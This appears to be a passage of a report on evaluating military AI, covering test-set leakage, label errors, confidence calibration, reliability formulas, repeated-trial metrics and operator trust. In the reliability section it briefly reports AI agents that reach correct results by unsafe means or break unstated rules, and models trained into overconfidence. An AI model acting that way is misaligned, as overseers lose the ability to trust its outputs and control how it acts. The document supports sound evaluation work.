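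Developers are not allowed to see the independent set because they could train on its images, deliberately or by accident, and the test would then no longer measure performance on unseen cases. Even an honest developer can inflate a score by using the test set to choose between versions. Suppose a contractor builds twenty versions of the aid, each of which would find 90 per cent of launchers in the long run, and tests them all on the same 100 launchers. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the twenty will typically find about 95 by luck. The contractor submits that version and reports 95 per cent, but on new images it will probably find only about 90 per cent.

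Training and test data can be hard to keep separate. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, studied systems that identify drones by their radio signals. Researchers in this field often cut a few long recordings into short segments and divide the segments at random between training and test data. Pieces of the same recording then end up in both, so a model can succeed by recognising the recording. Shulman trained a model to tell two types of drone apart and got an F1 score, averaged over the two types, of 0.74 with randomly divided segments. When whole recordings were kept for the test, the score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would achieve. The second figure is rough because the data included only four recordings of each drone, but a simulation with known answers showed the same effect. In the simulation, random division gave scores close to 100 per cent, although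 the best possible accuracy on new recordings was about 65 per cent.

Drone video of launchers carries the same risk, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. The manual's ban on shared items would not prevent it, since neighbouring frames are different items. Testers would need to hold back whole flights, and preferably whole locations.

Unrepresentative images can also train a model to rely on the wrong features. Networks have scored near 99 per cent on the standard MSTAR test for several years, but *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews evidence that they often use the ground around a vehicle to identify it. In one earlier experiment, removing the background cut a classifier's accuracy from 98 per cent to 33 per cent, close to the 27 per cent it reached with the vehicle hidden. In another study, accuracy was 50 to 60 per cent after researchers changed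 the backgrounds. If every launcher in the aid's training and test images stood on the same gravel, the aid could score highly by detecting the gravel.

Labels can be wrong as well. If a labeller overlooks a launcher and the aid misses it too, the test records no error and the score is too high. If the aid finds it, the test records a false alarm and the score is too low. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used collections of street scenes and everyday photographs in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. The number of labelled objects rose by 40 per cent in one collection, COCO, and by 60 per cent in another, KITTI, though part of the KITTI increase came from areas that the original labels marked to be ignored in scoring.

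Detectors' scores rose in some cases and fell in others. On COCO, the detector Grounding DINO fell from 56.9 to 52.1 on the usual 100-point measure. On Cityscapes, where the original labels were more complete, it rose from 34.2 to 43.8. The largest falls were on KITTI, among detectors tuned to its original labels, one of which dropped from 78.5 to 27.3. Most of the overlooked objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together, and a launcher in a drone image is often all three. An army that buys the aid should therefore find out who labelled the test images and how many launchers a second team of labellers would add.

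### Checking stated confidence against results

The aid is well calibrated if boxes with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time, and the same holds at other levels. To check this, testers group the outputs by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its outputs that are correct. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) explains that for a detector, testers group boxes rather than images because one image can contain hundreds of boxes. Here is an invented result for 1,000 boxes.

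| Stated confidence | Boxes | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 320 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 400 | 260 | 65% | 10 points |
| 55% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (boxes in group ÷ all boxes) × |average confidence − share right|

For this table it is 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 10 points, which researchers usually write as 0.10. Real scores vary more than these, so testers have to choose where to divide the groups, and different choices can give different results.

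The Brier score needs no groups. It compares each box's confidence with its outcome, which is 1 if the box is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A box with 95 per cent confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Lower scores are better. A system that always stated 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25, and the boxes in the table score 0.218.

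The two measures can rank aids differently. In the table, 690 of the 1,000 boxes are right. If the aid stated 69 per cent for every box, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.214, but the analyst could no longer use the scores to decide which boxes to check first. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the same warning about language models. If engineers instead corrected the three original confidence levels to 80, 65 and 55 per cent, the ECE would also be zero, but the Brier score would be better, at 0.205. The Brier scores differ because, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) explains, the measure penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

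An aid can be accurate but badly calibrated. If 95 per cent of its boxes are right but it states 60 per cent confidence in each, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.35. An aid that states 55 per cent confidence in each box and is right 55 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but nearly half its boxes are wrong.

Calibration also leaves out launchers that the aid never marks. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that missed objects have no confidence score to check. An aid that drew ten correct boxes, each with 99 per cent confidence, would look almost perfectly calibrated even if it had missed ninety other launchers.

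Every measure so far depends on a rule for deciding whether a box is right. Testers usually divide the area shared by the aid's box and the labelled box by the total area the two cover, and require a result of at least 0.5. Zhang and Su (2026) show in *Correctness Metric Matters* that this rule penalises small errors heavily when the target is small. In infrared drone images, a person may fill a box only 4 pixels wide and 12 high. If the aid's box is the same size but off by two pixels sideways and one vertically, it scores 0.30 and fails, although it plainly sits on the person. When Zhang and Su rescored the failed boxes with a distance-based measure, 83.8 per cent passed. They also found that a common calibration method made calibration worse on these images, because it trained the detector to lower its confidence in boxes that failed the overlap rule. An analyst who only needs to know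 where to look would probably accept a box two pixels off, so the army should choose the rule to suit the job.

A change in the share of launchers can also worsen calibration. Suppose engineers adjust the aid in the region with 2,000 launchers until its average stated confidence matches the share of alarms that are right, 83 per cent. In the region with 100 launchers, the aid will give the same kinds of vehicle the same scores, but only 16 per cent of alarms will be right.

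Engineers can often repair calibration by fitting a correction to the model's confidence scores after training, but this does not make the model better at detecting objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test on foggy street scenes in which the correction improved the confidence scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

### How well language models judge their own answers

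A language-model assistant can state its confidence as a number when a user asks. Chuan Guo and colleagues had documented overconfidence in earlier neural networks by 2017, but those results are weak evidence about current models, which researchers have tested directly.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, using an analysis plan they had publicly committed to in advance. On average the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. In one test, the models guessed how long a person would live and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. They were overconfident when the margin was one year, stating 34 per cent on average when the true chance was about 10. They were underconfident when the margin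 was twenty years, stating 81 per cent when the true chance was 92. If staff work follows the same pattern, an officer should discount a model's confidence most on the hardest questions.

Newer models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90 per cent confidence to all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5 per cent, but only 83 per cent were right. When Anthropic's Fable 5 stated 90 per cent or more, its confidence averaged 94.5 per cent and it was right 95 per cent of the time. Fable 5 became mildly overconfident when Sánchez added irrelevant documents. The grading software marked some correct answers wrong, which may explain part of the gap between confidence and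 accuracy.

More accurate models are not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Someone who guessed at random and stated 25 per cent confidence every time would expect a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five of the models did worse. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7 per cent of the questions right and scored 0.103. A human volunteer got only 70.5 per cent right but scored 0.105 by being more realistic about which answers were doubtful. *ConfidenceBench* claims that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this is weaker than it sounds because the model ranked first, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored 0.103.

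Giving a model more tools can widen the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. *Look It Up* (2025) found that web search made models more accurate overall but also overconfident. Claude Haiku 4.5's expected calibration error, which measures this gap, rose from 0.14 to 0.26. An army that tests an assistant without search and then fields it with search would need to measure calibration again.

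Confidence estimates can be useful for ranking even when they are badly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical problems that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to estimate the chance for each. After the team removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 62 per cent, but it solved only nine problems, or 10 per cent. It did better on the problems it was most confident about, solving 4 of the 17 to which it had given at least 75 per cent and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably have used the estimates to decide where to start, but not to predict how many problems the model would solve. Several of the solved problems shared a method, so the evidence for the ranking is weaker than nine successes would suggest. The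 model also made its estimates before attempting the problems, which is a different task from judging an answer it has already written.

Stated confidence can also fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of identifying which of several texts a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence either gave no useful sign of whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so a high number mostly reflected which model gave it. The paper cites work that traces overconfidence to training that rewards models for preferred or high-scoring answers, whereas models trained only to imitate examples tend to be better calibrated.

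These studies used questions whose answers are either right or wrong, but the planning problems given to COA-GPT have no single correct answer. If the tool gave a plan an 80 per cent chance of success, testers would need the results of many comparable plans to check that figure, and war games can only simulate those results. Testers could more easily check the tool's confidence in facts within the plan, such as whether a bridge can carry a tank.

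### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy counts every error equally. In the region with 100 launchers, the aid misses 5 launchers and raises 495 false alarms. Another aid might miss 50 and raise 450. Both make 500 errors and are 95 per cent accurate, but the second misses ten times as many launchers. If the army considers one miss as bad as twenty false alarms, the original aid's errors are as bad as 595 false alarms and the other's are as bad as 1,450. False alarms also differ in seriousness, since a mistake about a lorry in an empty field matters less than one about a lorry beside a school. The Defense Department's manual requires testers to evaluate the consequences of potential errors as well as measure accuracy.

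An average also doesn't show whether the aid makes the same mistakes each time. Suppose one aid misses 5 per cent of launchers at random, and another always misses the 5 per cent that are under camouflage netting. A second pass by the drone would raise the first aid's recall to almost 100 per cent but would not improve the second's. An enemy who discovered the second aid's weakness could put netting over every launcher. Testers can tell the two apart by running each aid on several images of the same launchers. They may also need to test models from more than one training run, because training on the same data can produce a different model each time, according to the manual. These tests don't show how long the aid will run without failing, which is a question of reliability.

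A good score under one set of conditions also does not guarantee a good score under another. In the standard MSTAR test, researchers train networks on images from a radar looking down at 17 degrees and test them on images taken at 15 degrees. The scores near 99 per cent therefore cover a change of only two degrees in viewing angle, and a drone flying higher or closer could easily change the angle by more.

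## Reliability: performing without failure over time

Engineers have calculated the reliability of equipment for decades, and the calculation works well for radios and gearboxes. Whether it works for an AI model depends on what counts as a failure and on where the test cases come from.

### The engineering definition

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will work without failure. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)* (2025), from an online reference work for systems engineers, lists four things that must be stated for that probability to be meaningful. An army might specify them for the launcher aid as follows.

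| Part | For the launcher aid |
|---|---|
| Function | Receive drone images, mark launchers and show the marks to the analyst |
| Failure | No new images processed for more than one minute |
| Period | A ten-hour shift |
| Conditions | Up to 40°C, on generator power, with images from two drones at once |

"95 per cent reliable" then means a 95 per cent chance that the aid runs for ten hours in that heat and under that workload without a gap of more than a minute. A contractor who is free to choose any of the four parts can usually reach 95 per cent.

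This table does not count wrong marks as failures. If the army also counts a missed launcher as a failure, the aid becomes much less reliable without any change to its software. Roltsch (2025) says in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing* that failure definitions and scoring criteria must be written down before any test. These define what counts as a failure, how severe it is, and whether to attribute it to the software, the hardware or an outside system. Without them, the buyer and contractor will argue after the test about whether a generator failure counts against the aid.

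SEBoK allows the period to be measured in cycles, miles or landings as well as hours. In *Reliability*, a short NASA note, Adams instead counts demands for equipment that works on request, such as a car starter.

### From a failure rate to a mission

The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate, λ. A system that is still working has the same chance of failing in the next minute whether it has run for an hour or a month. To find its chance of surviving a mission of t hours, divide the mission into n short steps. The chance of failing in any one step is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches exp(−λt). The mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/λ, which gives

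R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF)

A system with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 100 hours has a reliability of R = exp(−0.1) = 0.905 over a ten-hour shift, or about a 90 per cent chance of finishing it without a failure. Its chance of running for 100 hours without a failure is only exp(−1), or 37 per cent, though people easily misread the MTBF as a promise of 100 trouble-free hours. An army that wants a 99 per cent chance of finishing a ten-hour shift without a failure needs an MTBF of about 995 hours.

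Products with the same MTBF can also differ in their chance of completing a mission. Adams compares two products with a mean life of 100 hours. One fails at a constant rate and has a 90.5 per cent chance of completing a ten-hour mission. The other's failures cluster around 100 hours, in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 hours, and its chance is 98.8 per cent. For missions longer than about 121 hours, the first product is more likely to succeed. A buyer therefore needs to know how failures are spread over time as well as the average time between them.

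### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a system succeeds on each trial with probability R, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials without a failure is Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, testers need a test that a worse system would pass with a probability of no more than 1 − C. So Rⁿ must be at most 1 − C, and

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

| Reliability claimed | Trials without failure, 80% confidence | Trials without failure, 95% confidence |
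|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 29 |
| 99% | 161 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1,609 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 16,094 | 29,956 |

Each extra nine of reliability requires about ten times as many trials. The table includes an 80 per cent column because, according to Roltsch, programs often accept a 20 per cent risk of passing a system that falls short in order to limit the cost of testing. For continuous operation, the same reasoning gives a test time, so testers have to run a system for about 300 hours without a failure to show an MTBF of at least 100 hours with 95 per cent confidence.

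A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system with a true reliability of 99.9 per cent would still fail the 299-trial test about a quarter of the time. If testers allow one failure, they need 473 trials to support the same claim, but that system would fail only about 8 per cent of the time. Roltsch describes statistical methods that use earlier evidence to shorten tests by 40 to 60 per cent. The results of these shorter tests are only as sound as the earlier evidence, which for a retrained model comes from a different version.

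All these figures assume that the trials are independent and drawn from real use, and both conditions are hard to meet. Suppose testers show the aid 300 launchers filmed on ten flights, and whether the aid succeeds depends on the light and terrain of each flight. The test is then closer to ten independent trials than to 300, and ten successes support a reliability of only 74 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If all ten flights were over desert, that figure applies only to desert.

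This method is impractical for rare but severe failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that aviation certification aims to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Certifiers therefore have to rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the equipment. That evidence is thinner for a learned model because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. The Defense Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black-box components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios", and rare failures tend to occur in those scenarios.

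### Why learned software fits the model badly

Roltsch recalls that decades ago many engineers doubted that reliability applied to software. Software does not wear out, and the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study for the Pentagon, treats its failures as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same result each time. Engineers now generally accept that the concept applies to software, but the same doubts arise again, more strongly, about trained models.

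The absence of wear is the weakest of them, because the constant-rate formula already leaves out wear and some software does get worse the longer it runs. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A programming error had made its tracking less accurate with every hour of operation, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The launcher aid's ground station could have a similar fault, and testers could look for it by running the station for a week, but the model inside would not change during that time.

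A more serious difficulty is that a frozen image model's failures depend on when difficult images arrive. Two identical gearboxes fail at different times because metal and loads vary, but a model that misses a launcher under netting will usually miss it again if given the same image, whether in the first hour or the hundredth. An MTBF measured over quiet desert therefore reflects how rarely difficult images appeared there, and it will not hold on a busy front.

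Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Rabanser and colleagues note that even with that randomness switched off, small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic can change the output.

Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses. If two radios each have a 10 per cent chance of failing on a mission, and they fail independently, a crew that carries both has a 1 per cent chance of losing contact. A second copy of the launcher aid does not add this protection, because it will miss the same launcher in the same image. Buying the second model from another company may help less than it seems. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 current models sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy. In one set on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models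 failed the same question. The models answered it wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts, and gave 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

When a system's output is open-ended, people may disagree about whether it has failed. A plan from COA-GPT, the Army's planning assistant, might be sound but late, or might reach the right objective by a road that the order ruled out. Rabanser and colleagues describe agents that reach a correct result by unsafe means, or whose result looks acceptable but breaks an unstated rule. Someone has to decide which of these count as failures before any formula for failure-free operation can be applied.

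The assumption of a constant rate also fails for multi-step tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tracked AI agents through long decision-making tasks and found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a task to 0.44 in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after making a mistake. A tester who extrapolated from short tasks to long ones would therefore underestimate the error rate.

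### Reliability per use

The standard reply to these objections is to stop measuring by the hour and measure by the use. Software engineers describe how people will use a system with an operational profile, which lists the demands the system will meet and how often each will occur. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the usual formula, here in words:

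probability of failure on the next demand = sum over all demands of (how often the demand occurs × 1 if the system fails on it, 0 if not)

This addresses the repeated-failure objection. The system's response to each input may be fixed, but nobody knows which input will come next, so reliability is still a probability. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) adapted the measure to image classifiers. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, from the same year, described testing by operational profile as established for conventional software but still in its infancy for machine learning.

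A system's estimated reliability depends on the user's operating conditions as well as on the system itself. The aid that finds 92 of every 100 launchers over desert finds only 55 over forest. If each missed launcher counts as a failure, a crew that meets 90 per cent of its launchers over desert and the rest over forest faces a failure probability of 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.45, or about 12 per cent. A crew that meets 80 per cent of them over forest faces about 38 per cent. Zhao reports a real case with very similar numbers. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 90.9 per cent on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2 per cent on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two kinds of task.

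With failure defined this way, reliability on a single demand is accuracy weighted to reflect real use. The engineering definition also covers performance over a series of demands. The aid finds 88 per cent of launchers on average, but if its misses are independent, the first crew's chance of finding ten launchers in a row is 0.883¹⁰, or about 29 per cent.

An operational profile also shows why counting bugs is a poor way to judge reliability. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years. If a contractor reports correcting 100 errors in the launcher aid, readers learn little about its reliability unless the report also states how often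 analysts would have encountered those errors.

The reply has limits, and Zhao lists most of them. It depends on knowing the profile, which a company can estimate from its customer records. An army has no such records for a future war, and the enemy will determine part of the profile. The people who judge whether an output is correct also make mistakes. If labellers mislabel 1 per cent of test images, the test can hardly support a claim of 99.9 per cent. Any change of version may also invalidate the estimate.

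A profile can also be too coarse, such as when it lists "count the vehicles in this image" as one demand even though small changes in wording or layout determine whether the model succeeds. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, when one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a set of four related questions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. A tester who tried a single version of the question would most likely have picked one the model could answer.

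Zhao concludes that these difficulties call for better modelling but do not change the meaning of reliability. Zhao's sample claim for a customer-service assistant is that, with 95 per cent confidence, the probability of a serious failure in one billing conversation is below 2.5 per cent for a stated group of customers and a stated version of the assistant. By the formula above, 119 independent conversations without a serious failure would support this claim. Zhao acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the complete method.

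Rabanser and colleagues are more doubtful about applying the classical formula to AI agents. They argue that failure, the profile and the operating conditions are all poorly defined for a system that may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so the formula would require assumptions that do not hold. They propose simpler behavioural measures in the meantime and expect formal definitions to follow. Among military systems, the classical method better suits an image aid with one job, a known sensor and countable errors, which is close to the systems engineers devised the method for, while these doubts apply more to a planning agent with access to many tools.

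### Consistent, correct, or usually right

ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, defines reliability differently, as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The definition doesn't mention probability, a time period or stated conditions. By contrast, parts guidance from NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship and weapons engineering command, calls time "the cornerstone of reliability".

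European defence specialists have adopted the ISO/IEC wording with an addition. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), published by the European Defence Agency, says that a reliable system provides the required predictions and decisions "consistently correctly" while in operation. The metrics it suggests cover performance on familiar and slightly unfamiliar data, recognition of very unfamiliar data, calibration of confidence, and resistance to manipulated inputs. Failure rates appear instead under "dependability", and mean time to failure under "availability". An engineer and an AI specialist who each looked up reliability in their own references would find different tests.

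*Measuring Reliability*, a British discussion card produced with the defence ministry's research laboratory, uses "reliability" even more broadly. Its considerations for reliability testing include fluency of output, adaptability to new tasks, and fairness. The card does offer one usable threshold, which is that an AI system replacing people should be at least as reliable as they were.

In everyday speech, a reliable tool is one that is usually right, which is closer to accuracy than to performing without failure over time. The same aid can therefore be reliable in one sense but not the other.

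| Behaviour of the aid | Engineering meaning, if only a stoppage is a failure | ISO/IEC meaning | Everyday meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks well but freezes every 20 hours on average | Unreliable: 61% chance of finishing a ten-hour shift | Doubtful, since freezing is not intended | Reliable, to an analyst who minds only the marks |
| Never freezes, but marks every grain silo as a launcher | Reliable | Consistent, but not as intended | Unreliable where silos are common |
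| Never freezes, but marks the same launcher on some passes and not on others | Reliable | Unreliable | Depends how often it misses |

The grain-silo aid shows why the definition needs the word "intended". Without it, a system that was wrong in the same way every time would meet the definition. Some measures of consistency do give such a system a high score. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and use the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, to score how consistently an agent succeeds or fails. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64.

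They chose the formula to separate consistency from accuracy, which is useful because operators can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails but cannot plan around one that fails at random. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which studied agents that try to reproduce published scientific results, likewise counts an agent as consistent if it is "dependably correct or incorrect". The score becomes misleading when a supplier quotes it as "reliability" to a buyer who takes the word to mean that the system works.

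### One success in k tries, or success in all k

Researchers who test AI agents now often run each task several times and report two figures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. Pass^k, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and its tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

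Testers calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task, then average each measure over all the tasks. Together, the two measures can distinguish agents that have the same success rate on a single try. Suppose one agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both succeed on 50 per cent of single tries. Over four tries, the first still scores 50 per cent on both measures. The second has a 94 per cent chance of solving a task at least once (pass@4) and a 6 per cent chance of solving it every time (pass^4). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises many papers for reporting only the single-try figure, often from a single run.

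The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether someone can recognise a success. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten versions of a program and keep the one that works, but an officer who receives one plan and cannot quickly check it needs pass^k.

Three studies from 2026 show that AI systems can succeed on a single try far more often than they succeed repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues required success on all four related questions in a set, four times each. *FinancialAuditBench* ran financial-audit tasks eight times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* ran 507 business tasks 20 times each.

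| Study | Tries that must all succeed | Model | One try | Every try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | 16 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| | | Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| | | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | 8 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| | | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | 20 | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
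| | | GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% |

On the business tasks, another model, Kimi-K3, solved 94 per cent at least once in 20 tries but only 18 per cent every time. Rankings can also change when every try must succeed. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest single-try score of the 11 models on the audit tasks, but it beat GPT-6 Astra when all eight tries had to succeed. GPT-6 Astra kept most of its score over 20 tries at business tasks but lost most of it over eight tries at audits, so an army could not treat a model's consistency on one job as evidence that it would be consistent on another.

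Pass^k resembles the engineer's probability of failure-free operation, but it covers only repeated attempts at the same task. Claude Opus 5.5's 44 per cent is its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on one randomly chosen audit task. Its chance of succeeding on eight different tasks, drawn at random from the same collection, is 0.69⁸, or about 5 per cent. The repeated-task figure is higher because it comes mostly from easy tasks that the model solves every time. A staff officer's day consists mostly of different tasks, so the lower figure is the better guide, provided that the test tasks resemble the officer's.

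Test questions rarely match those a system meets in ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one earlier model had failed it, which is a good way to find weaknesses but exaggerates how often failures occur in ordinary work. Zhao distinguishes looking for faults from estimating how often they will occur, and warns that a test built for one purpose does not automatically serve the other. People also make mistakes on such questions. Four people answered the original question in each of Kelly and colleagues' sets, and 90.8 per cent of their answers were right, even after the team had dropped the questions that people found hardest. The best models did better than that on a single try. They might meet the British card's threshold, which compares a system with the people it replaces.

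The models did worst on image tasks. About 73 per cent of their wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, often because objects were partly hidden. More time to reason helped much less with image tasks than with text. Roughly half of the shortfall in the every-try score came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions that it failed only sometimes. Repeating a query and taking the majority answer could reduce the occasional failures but not the consistent ones.

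### Whether better models are more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. The team ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They used twelve metrics to measure consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety. They kept safety out of the overall score so that good averages could not hide rare disasters.

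Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. Confidence calibration improved noticeably, but consistency did not. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Part of this result may come from the consistency formula. When a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score on that task drops from 1 to 0. Raising the success rate from 30 to 70 per cent leaves the score at 0.16. Small models that fail the same hard tasks every time score 1 on them. The study also used only two sets of tasks and one software framework for each.

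Studies that count successes give a more favourable picture. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared a weaker and a stronger model on diagnosing the causes of system faults, with three runs per case. The stronger model solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more cases at least once, but it solved just 7–8 per cent of cases on some runs and not others, compared with 32–36 per cent for the weaker model. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. So the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy holds for reliability as Rabanser and colleagues define it, but may not hold for a buyer who wants to know what share of tasks a system will get right on every run.

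AI agents can also fail more often when conditions are harder. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions that contained added hazards. The five best models solved 92.9 per cent of the ordinary tasks but 46.3 per cent of the versions with hazards. Thirteen models attempted each task four times. For every one of them, more of the decline came from tasks it could no longer solve at all than from tasks it now solved only sometimes, so letting the agents try again would not have recovered most of the loss.

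Evaluators would have to adapt repeated runs to each military system. They could submit the same order to COA-GPT 16 times, but they would need to show the launcher aid different images of the same launchers, since a frozen model should give the same answer each time it is given the same image.

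## Calibrated trust: when operators rely on a system as much as it deserves

Analysts who use the launcher aid every night never see its recall or probability of failure. They decide how far to depend on it from the boxes it shows them, the errors they later learn about, and what an instructor told them. Their trust is calibrated when it matches what the aid can and cannot do. This is separate from confidence calibration, which concerns only the model's scores.

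### How trust forms and changes

An analyst forms an expectation of how well the aid will work from what they have seen and heard about it. This expectation shapes the analyst's trust, which influences whether they accept a given box. If the analyst then learns the outcome of that decision, such as a confirmed launcher or a false report about a farm lorry, they adjust the expectation. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*, emphasise the start of this process, since people can form adequate expectations, and reasonably accept or reject a system's outputs, only if they assess the system accurately.

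Analysts often get too little feedback to do this. An analyst who passes a sighting to headquarters may never hear whether it was a launcher, and will rarely learn about launchers the aid missed. False alarms are easier to notice, because the analyst is already looking at the marked vehicle. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which false alarms reduced trust more than misses did. It also cites evidence that trust falls more when a system gets worse than it rises when the system improves by a similar amount. If analysts react the same way, tuning the aid to miss fewer launchers could reduce their trust, because the aid would also raise more false alarms.

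People also transfer trust from one machine to another. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system tended to carry that level of trust over to others. Razin and Alexander describe a reverse effect they call contagion, where a failure in one function lowers trust in unrelated functions. They report that the public tends to trust new technology too much at first, since most people assume a machine works as advertised until it fails.

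The most widely cited account of trust in automation comes from John Lee and Katrina See. In 2004 they defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Mayer and colleagues had earlier defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention to act. Lee and See adapted the three factors in that model, ability, benevolence and integrity, to machines. According to Liebherr and colleagues, users in Lee and See's account judge a system's performance, the intent behind it and its predictability. Their trust then guides their reliance on the system but does not fully determine it.

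Lee and See also used the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The aid finds 92 of every 100 launchers over desert and 55 over forest, or about 74 in 100 overall if there are equal numbers in each. An analyst who expects 74 everywhere is right on average, but trusts the aid too little over desert and too much over forest.

### Three official and academic definitions

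The US Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a Defense Department body that works on confidence in hardware and software, divides trust into two parts. Trustworthiness is how much a party deserves trust, and "trustwillingness" is how much trust a party gives. JFAC defines calibrated trust as "the alignment of one party's trustwillingness of another party's trustworthiness", and vice versa. The "vice versa" makes sense for two allied units but not for the launcher aid, because an image model cannot place the right amount of trust in the analyst.

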